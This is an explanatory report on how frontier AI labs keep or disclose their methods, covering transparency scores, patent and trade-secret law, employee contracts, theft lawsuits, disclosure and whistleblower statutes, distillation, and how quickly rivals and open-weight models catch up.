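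The total score is also a poor guide to how much a lab reveals about building AI. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both below OpenAI, despite their open weights and technical reports. More than a third of the points are for information about a model's use, such as who its customers are and how the company enforces its rules, and companies outside the United States fell behind American ones on these points. The 34 points for data, computing power and methods are more relevant here, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that IBM, which scored 95 overall, was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. This suggests that a company can disclose far more than the frontier labs do, though IBM has less of a technical lead to lose.

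### What is still public

The index broadly supports Carlini's description of what companies disclose and what they keep secret. On average, companies earned about half of the available points for information about use and nearly half for information about the model and its risks, but only 27% for information about the resources and methods used to build it.

A frontier lab usually publishes a system card with each new model. The card describes how the lab tested the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and what safeguards it added. The labs also publish research on security flaws, on monitoring models and on making them behave as intended. Outsiders can learn a lot from this, but often can't check it. Wan and colleagues found that few companies gave enough detail for anyone else to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the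 test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions whose answers it has already seen.

Labs sometimes publish these documents late or not at all. Google was late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta released the weights for Llama 4 but published no technical report. California and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure about the risks of advanced models, so safety documents will probably outlast other kinds of voluntary publication.

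The leading American labs now mostly keep their models' architecture, training data and training methods private. In the 2025 index, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

The heads of the labs have promised to be more open. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September 2026 that the company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that month that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that the labs start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, which they already know. This would be a fair test of the promises. Rivals might learn something about a lab's efficiency but would not learn its methods, and the public could see how quickly the labs were scaling up.

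### Models that the public cannot use

For several years after GPT-3, labs kept their methods secret but sold access to their best models, so anyone could still find out what those models did. More recently, they have begun to withhold the models themselves.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because it judged the model to be far better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had equally good tools. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Anthropic's caution therefore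 had some basis, though Anthropic itself held the strongest evidence for it.

The public waited about two months for a model comparable to Mythos. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was in the same class but had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By November, Fable and Mythos were two ways of using the same underlying model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI ended its staged release of GPT-2 by publishing the weights, which Anthropic has not done with its model.

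An announcement like the one in April at least lets outsiders know that a model exists and rivals know what is possible, though not how to do it. Outsiders may hear nothing about a model that a lab uses only for its own work. Sometimes a lab publishes such a model's output, such as a mathematical proof. Mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model, but they can't examine how the lab trained the model or what else it can do. Labs usually publish system cards when they announce or release a model, so a model that stays inside the lab may have no public safety document.

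## How does intellectual-property law shape what is disclosed?

A lab that invents a better way to train models can patent the method or keep it as a trade secret. A patent gives the inventor an exclusive right, usually for 20 years from the application, in return for publishing how the invention works. Trade-secret law protects valuable information from theft, but only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trade-secret protection suits most training methods better, so the law tends to reinforce the secrecy that labs already want for commercial reasons. Some newer laws instead require developers to publish information about their data and safety work.

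### What each kind of protection covers

American law makes it hard to patent an algorithm. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that nobody can patent an abstract idea just by running it on a computer. Under the *Alice* test, examiners and judges first ask whether a patent claim is directed to an abstract idea, which includes mathematics. If it is, they ask whether the claim adds an "inventive concept" that makes it eligible for a patent. In April 2025, the appeals court for patents applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. It rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts because they only applied known methods to a new kind of data.

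A new training method has a better chance of qualifying for a patent, since it may improve the model itself. But the outcome is hard to predict, as DeepMind found with a method for teaching a model a second task without making it forget the first. The method penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the first task. An appeal board at the US patent office decided that this was an abstract idea. In September 2025 a panel that included the office's new director overruled the board on that point, reasoning that the method improved how the model worked. The panel left in place the board's separate finding that the method was obvious.

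A trade secret needs no application and has no time limit. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the information must be valuable because other people don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can then sue anyone who acquires, uses or discloses it improperly, for example by theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality. The owner has no claim against a rival who makes the same discovery independently or who buys a product and works out how it was made.

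A July 2026 ruling on the burden of proof makes it somewhat harder to win a trade-secret case in the courts where most American AI companies sue one another. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, overturned a $40 million verdict in a case unrelated to AI. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that the defendant must prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered.

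The requirement to take reasonable steps to keep information secret also discourages casual openness. If a lab lets its staff describe a method freely at conferences, it may have no secret left to protect when somebody takes the code. Passwords, restricted access and signed confidentiality agreements keep information inside the lab and are also the evidence it will need in court.

### One method, two routes

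Suppose a lab finds that training text works better in an order determined by a small helper model. The new order cuts the cost of each $500 million training run by $100 million.

If an AI lab wants a patent, its lawyers must describe the method well enough for another engineer to use it. They will try to claim an improvement in how the computer runs, because a claim to "sorting documents by a score" could be rejected as an abstract idea. The patent office publishes most applications after 18 months, unless the government orders secrecy, and usually takes longer than that to decide whether to grant the patent. If it then refuses, rivals can read the method and the lab has no patent on it. The lab can avoid this by asking the office to publish only if it grants the patent, but it must then give up patent protection abroad.

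If the office grants the patent, the lab can stop a rival from using the method even if the rival invented it independently, which a trade secret would not allow. But the lab may never learn that a rival is using the method, because the rival trains its model inside its own data centre and the finished model need not reveal the order of its training text. A court would not let the lab look inside without some reason to suspect infringement. An American patent also does not cover training in China or Britain, and a rival that has read the patent may find another way of ordering the text that the claims do not cover. By the time a court decides, the labs will have trained several new generations of models.

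With a trade secret, the lab starts saving money at once and tells nobody. If it trains two large models before anyone else finds the trick, it saves $200 million while its rivals pay full price. The protection fails in several common situations, however:

- **A rival finds the same order by experiment.** The lab has no claim. If the rival then patents the method, the lab could even become the defendant. American law gives earlier users a defence, but generally only if they had been using the method commercially for at least a year before the rival applied.
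- **A researcher leaves with the code.** The lab can sue the researcher, and can sue the new employer if it can show that the employer improperly acquired or used the secret.
- **A researcher leaves with only the idea in mind.** The researcher still owes the lab confidentiality, but it is much harder to prove a breach or to separate the secret from general skill.
- **Someone publishes it.** The lab can sue the person who leaked it, but a court can't make the rest of the industry forget.

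Most labs would choose secrecy over a patent for an invention that rivals could use without being noticed. A patent's main advantage is protection against independent discovery, which is worth little if the lab can't see what its rivals are doing. Patents are more useful for inventions that outsiders can inspect, such as chips, devices and features that customers can see.

### Why Google patents methods that it publishes

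Google filed its first patent application on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before its researchers posted the paper describing it. Google received the patent in October 2019, after OpenAI had built GPT-2 on the published design. Google is not known to have sued any rival lab over the patent.

Google gave up no secrecy by applying for the patent, since the paper was going to reveal the method anyway. Filing before publication also preserved its chance of getting patents abroad. American law allows inventors to apply up to a year after publication, but in Europe publishing first usually rules out a patent. Large technology companies often hold patents mainly as a defence, because a rival that sues them for infringement can expect a countersuit. Publishing a paper provides some of this protection, since nobody can later patent what it has made public. A company that only wanted to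 stop others from patenting a method could therefore publish it without applying for a patent.

This combination suits a company that has already decided to publish, but it gives the company little reason to publish its best current methods. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo shows how a company can publish and still keep its current methods private. A lab can file a patent application, use the method privately for six months and then release the paper, a year before the patent office would have published the application. The researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues followed into industry filed more patents and wrote fewer papers, as one would expect if companies patent inventions when they can enforce the patents and keep the rest secret.

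### Contracts with the people who know

AI companies usually ask new staff to sign an agreement to keep company information confidential, even after they leave, and to give the company ownership of what they invent at work. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li lists breach of such an agreement as its first claim, before trade-secret theft. Breach of contract can be simpler to prove, but the agreement binds only the person who signed it.

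A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a certain time. California has refused to enforce almost all of these clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed in other states. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic right away, as long as they take no files and reveal no secrets.

Britain allows non-competes that protect a legitimate business interest and go no further than is reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using them to make some of its British staff wait up to a year, on full pay, before joining a competitor. DeepMind said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. Paying a year's salary may be a cheap way for the company to let a researcher's knowledge go out of date, but even with pay, a year away is a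 serious loss for the researcher because the field changes every few weeks.

A Californian court can sometimes impose a similar restriction on a particular person. After xAI sued Li, Judge Rita Lin forbade him to communicate about generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI withdrew its job offer. xAI could not have written this restriction into his contract, and a judge would impose it only after seeing evidence that he had taken something.

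Companies have also used contracts to prevent criticism, which has much less to do with intellectual property. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused to sign, though he thought his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

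A confidentiality agreement alone would have protected OpenAI's methods. The non-disparagement terms also covered opinions and already public facts, so they mainly shielded the company's reputation. They also made public statements by former staff harder to interpret, because outsiders couldn't tell whether someone had nothing critical to say or had signed the terms.

### Stolen files and the Ding case

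The best-known criminal case over AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023 (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Prosecutors said its documents contained a proposal to copy and improve Google's system.

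In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft, and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found no such proof and threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Nothing at the trial suggested that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

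The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a smaller fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities under a law against significant theft of American trade secrets. The Beijing venture firm MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

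The sentence came more than four years after the first uploads. The case may deter other engineers, but the material is still gone, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out. The sanctions also show that the government can treat a theft as a foreign-policy matter without proving in court that a foreign state was involved.

### Suing a rival lab

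xAI's dispute with OpenAI shows how much harder it is to reach the company that hires the suspected thief. In the suit against Li, filed in August 2025, xAI said that he had helped to develop its chatbot Grok, accepted a job at OpenAI, sold $7 million of xAI stock and taken the company's secrets. Li denies wrongdoing. The suit was still open in June 2026, and the FBI had opened a criminal investigation, which put Li in the awkward position that any answer he gave in the civil case might help prosecutors.

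In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, over Li and seven other former employees. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026), two of the eight had downloaded xAI's source code, while two others had, in the judge's words, "simply left xAI for OpenAI". She found no facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged anyone to take secrets or had used them. The parties disputed the meaning of one message, "nw!", which an OpenAI recruiter sent Li four hours after he took the code. xAI thought it meant "no way!" and OpenAI said it meant "no worries". Lin held that under either reading, it did not prove the recruiter had asked for the files or seen them.

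xAI's second version concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it in June without permission to amend it again. Employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, she reasoned, and a contrary ruling could make them liable whenever they did so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI has appealed. Its opening brief, described in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), argues that she set "an impossibly high bar" and gave wrongdoers a roadmap for escaping liability.

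Both positions have some merit. If hiring someone who took files were enough to make a company liable, labs would be afraid to recruit from each other, and workers in California would be much less free to change jobs. But a company that suspects a rival is using its methods usually needs the rival's records to prove it, and it can't get them unless its suit survives the first stage. Lin ruled only on whether xAI had alleged enough, and no court has examined OpenAI's models for xAI's methods.

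A plaintiff can sometimes cite a rival's rapid progress as evidence of trade-secret theft. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, discusses WeRide, a self-driving car company that accused former executives of copying its source code and founding a rival. In 2019 Judge Edward Davila granted WeRide a preliminary injunction, partly because the new company's cars had become so capable so quickly. This argument would be weaker between frontier labs, because they all improve quickly and there are many innocent explanations for catching up.

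Davila is now hearing the largest new case of 2026, which Apple filed in July against OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer. The case concerns consumer devices and their manufacture, so it won't settle much about training methods. But Apple accuses OpenAI's own people of conspiring to extract secrets from Apple staff, the kind of allegation Lin found missing from xAI's suit. OpenAI denies the accusation and says Apple is trying to stop employees from leaving by treating ordinary job interviews as theft.

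At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's information, but called Apple's request to inspect OpenAI's devices a "huge ask" (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI agreed that day not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. OpenAI has also accused a former employee of sending more than a hundred of its confidential files to personal accounts before returning to Apple, which says it has found no evidence of this. The trial will not begin until July 2027 (AppleInsider, *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027*, 2026).

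### Laws that require disclosure

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. Developers whose generative AI is available to the public in California must post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law has no general exemption for trade secrets.

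xAI sued the state three days before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a complaint quoted by Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). One of its arguments is that trade secrets are property, so a law that forces a company to publish them takes that property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. xAI also argues that the law compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment.

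In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's law on AI training data. He accepted that xAI had a right to sue but found its property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. To win on that point, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* stresses that the ruling did not decide that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state. CAIDP, an AI policy centre, expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026, according to its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

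xAI's fears look exaggerated so far. Hattingh, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries. Neither would have given away its data recipe willingly, so both must think that a fairly general description is enough. Nobody yet knows whether California will demand more. If it does, xAI's argument will become stronger, because a detailed list of sources and proportions would be useful to a rival.

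California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk. It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is one of the few legal duties that cover models the public has never seen, but the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

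A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes under SB 53, along with information that would endanger security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the developer makes the first decision about what counts as a secret, and outside readers can't easily challenge that decision without seeing the missing passage.

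New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much of California's approach, including the allowance for redactions. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could partly solve the problem of redactions, since an auditor may be able to check a secret document and publish a conclusion about it. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that how well this works will depend heavily on how much the labs must show the auditors.

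The European Union asks for more technical detail but makes little of it public. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the model's design, training methods, data and computing power, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials must protect any trade secrets it contains. The public receives a summary of the training content, which is meant to be broad but not technically detailed. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to send risk reports to the AI Office and, where necessary, to publish summaries without sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

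These laws mostly require labs to disclose risks, incidents and the general nature of the data, with the more sensitive material going to regulators. None of them forces a lab to tell its rivals how to train a better model. Companies may reasonably worry that a regulator could leak the information, or that a good description of a danger could reveal a new capability, but these concerns support handling the information carefully more than withholding it from everyone.

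### Protection for whistleblowers

American trade-secret law lets employees reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. They do not have the same protection if they reveal it to a journalist.

This exception leaves a gap for AI, because a company can do something dangerous that no law forbids. In June 2024, soon after the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that companies should still be able to protect trade secrets.

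SB 53 fills part of the gap by protecting certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them, and large developers must offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

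SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem while improving a training method may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 does not protect contractors either, although labs use many of them to test models. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law covers some contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

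## How long can an AI secret be kept?

Rivals usually match a frontier lab's new model within three to ten months of its release. The lab may have known how to build the model long before releasing it, so some secrets last a year or more. Courts can punish theft, but rivals often learn secrets legally by hiring the lab's researchers, studying its finished product, or coming up with the same idea themselves.

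### Methods and weights

A method can be short enough to explain over lunch, but stealing a model's weights means copying a very large file. The 816 billion parameters of Meta's Muse Spark Open take up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes each. A lab can therefore protect its weights by keeping few copies, restricting which people and programs can read them, and limiting how much data can leave the machines that store them.

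None of this stops an engineer from describing a training trick to a new colleague. To protect its methods, a lab has to control who learns them in the first place. It can review papers before publication and practise compartmentalisation, the rule that people learn only what their own task requires, but then its own researchers can't help each other as much.

In early 2023, according to the *New York Times*, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's designs from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems that held the models. The weights of Meta's first Llama model did leak that year, when someone posted them online about a week after Meta gave selected researchers access in February.

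In 2024 the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attack a lab's model weights, and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would take years of further investment. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which players run governments and AI companies. The theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. This is evidence of what players expect states to do, but it doesn't measure how often states steal such secrets.

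Stolen weights lose much of their value within months, as better models appear. A thief who steals only a method still has to train a model, but the method can improve every model the thief trains.

### Researchers who change jobs

Three direct competitors hired 60% of the people who recently left Google DeepMind, according to the Zeki data that Nolan reported. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move.

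Anthropic loses few people. In 2025 it hired 22 for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and three at Meta. But its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, most of that staff has been there for less than a year, so the company has to trust many newcomers with its methods. The figures also don't measure what the people who leave know, and one well-placed researcher may be enough to pass on an idea.

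These moves probably spread secrets faster among American labs than from America to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Early-career researchers also earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

### Hints and independent discovery

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a secret from something its owner had to publish. A software fix, for example, reveals where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A lab's product announcement reveals much less than a code fix, but AI may also make those hints cheaper to follow up.

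News that something works is also a hint. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab succeeds, others put in the effort knowing it can pay off. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public.

Labs may also make the same discovery without any hint. They read the same papers, use similar chips and run into the same problems, so when one team has a new idea, others are often close to it.

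### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It withheld the model's size, its data and the details of the training method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one factor.

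DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1.

DeepSeek's paper described an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without any worked examples. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each problem several times, and the training method favoured the attempts that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek first trained R1 itself on thousands of worked examples, mainly to make its reasoning readable, and then added further rounds of training. The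 paper also described two approaches that had failed, but DeepSeek did not release its training data.

DeepSeek published the comparison method in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, so it did not get the method from o1. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

DeepSeek may still have copied from OpenAI. OpenAI said the same month that it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Competitors had also learned from OpenAI's announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the money. R1 shows that a rival could match o1 in about four months without the recipe, but not how much of the work DeepSeek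 did alone.

The four months also cover only the time after o1 became public. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which it later identified as a forerunner of the work that became o1. Counted from that report, OpenAI's lead lasted about 14 months, though the early version may have been far from the finished method.

### Distillation

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer trained it. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of text, less than a three-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V3, the model R1 was built on. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion tokens.

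A distilled model is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. R1 answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests and poorly elsewhere, and a developer that wants strong reasoning across many tasks probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a lab get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

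On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July, according to Reuters.

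An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate fits the second view better, because it leaves part of the gap for Chinese labs to close by other means.

A lab can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding its models' reasoning or keeping its best models to itself. The first two measures make copying slower and more expensive, but anyone who can use a model can still collect its answers.

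### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In September 2026 OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, partly because of a rumour. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on it privately with help from several companies' AI models. On 15 August they found a blow-up for the Euler equations, a version without viscosity, in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force.

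OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that on 1 September the company heard that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Prompted by this and by the performance of a new internal model, it set its agents to work on all the open problems the same day. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had found a Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth outside force.

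The rumour was mostly wrong. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of posts from the time, includes one by Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, in which he tried to trace it. None of the OpenAI employees spreading the rumour could point to a source outside the company. Glazer learned that in the original version of the rumour, Claude had proved that Navier–Stokes solutions always stay smooth and also the Hodge conjecture, an unrelated problem, neither of which Buckmaster and Alpöge had done.

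Buckmaster published his account the night before OpenAI announced its proof. He had heard about the proof from OpenAI on 6 September, and he called the word "forced" "a bright red flag" because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he had put all the drafts for the project into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them and got no answer. But he wrote that he did not know whether it had used his data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

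Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports a further allegation that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pressed for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication. It first said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The day after the announcement, it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project.

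Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing about someone else's progress. The evidence that it copied the method is much weaker. The official problem allows a disproof to use a smooth outside force, and OpenAI says it gave every version of the problem to separate groups of agents. Both teams also relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's Euler result, unlike the pair's, needed no outside force.

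OpenAI may have needed only the rumour, and even that possibility is worrying for anyone trying to keep a secret. OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer about $15 million, which a large lab can easily spend on a guess. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Live Science, warned that researchers may now have reason to stop sharing promising directions at all. However, mathematics is unusually well suited to guessing from a rumour, because a computer can check a proof. A lab that hears of a rival's new training method still has to train a model to find out whether it has guessed correctly.

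### How far behind are the followers?

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a technical lead lasts, because the developers of open-weight models mostly lack access to the leaders' methods and anyone can test the models they release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in hacking ability at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

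| Source | Ability measured | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Computer security | Summer 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Understanding furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

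The lag seems to be longer on harder or less familiar work. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short security tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. *How far behind are open models* also found a longer lag on private tests (8–10 months) than on public ones (4–6 months).

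SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap between frontier labs and their followers widens and narrows in a cycle, which an average hides. A frontier lab jumps ahead with an advance, such as reasoning, and other labs then work out what it did and catch up until the next advance. The article concludes, "Nothing stays secret forever." That may be too strong, because a follower can match a model's scores by a different method and never learn the original one.

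### Computing power or secret methods?

Leaders could stay ahead even if they had no secrets. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. Hardware turns an investment *i* into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the training method turns those operations into performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better methods raise *f*ₐ. Each improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it, but it also lets the biggest spender reach a higher level. Secret methods widen this lead, but even if everyone shares every method, smaller labs only reach levels the leader has already passed. They catch up only if performance hits a ceiling or they start spending as much as the leader.

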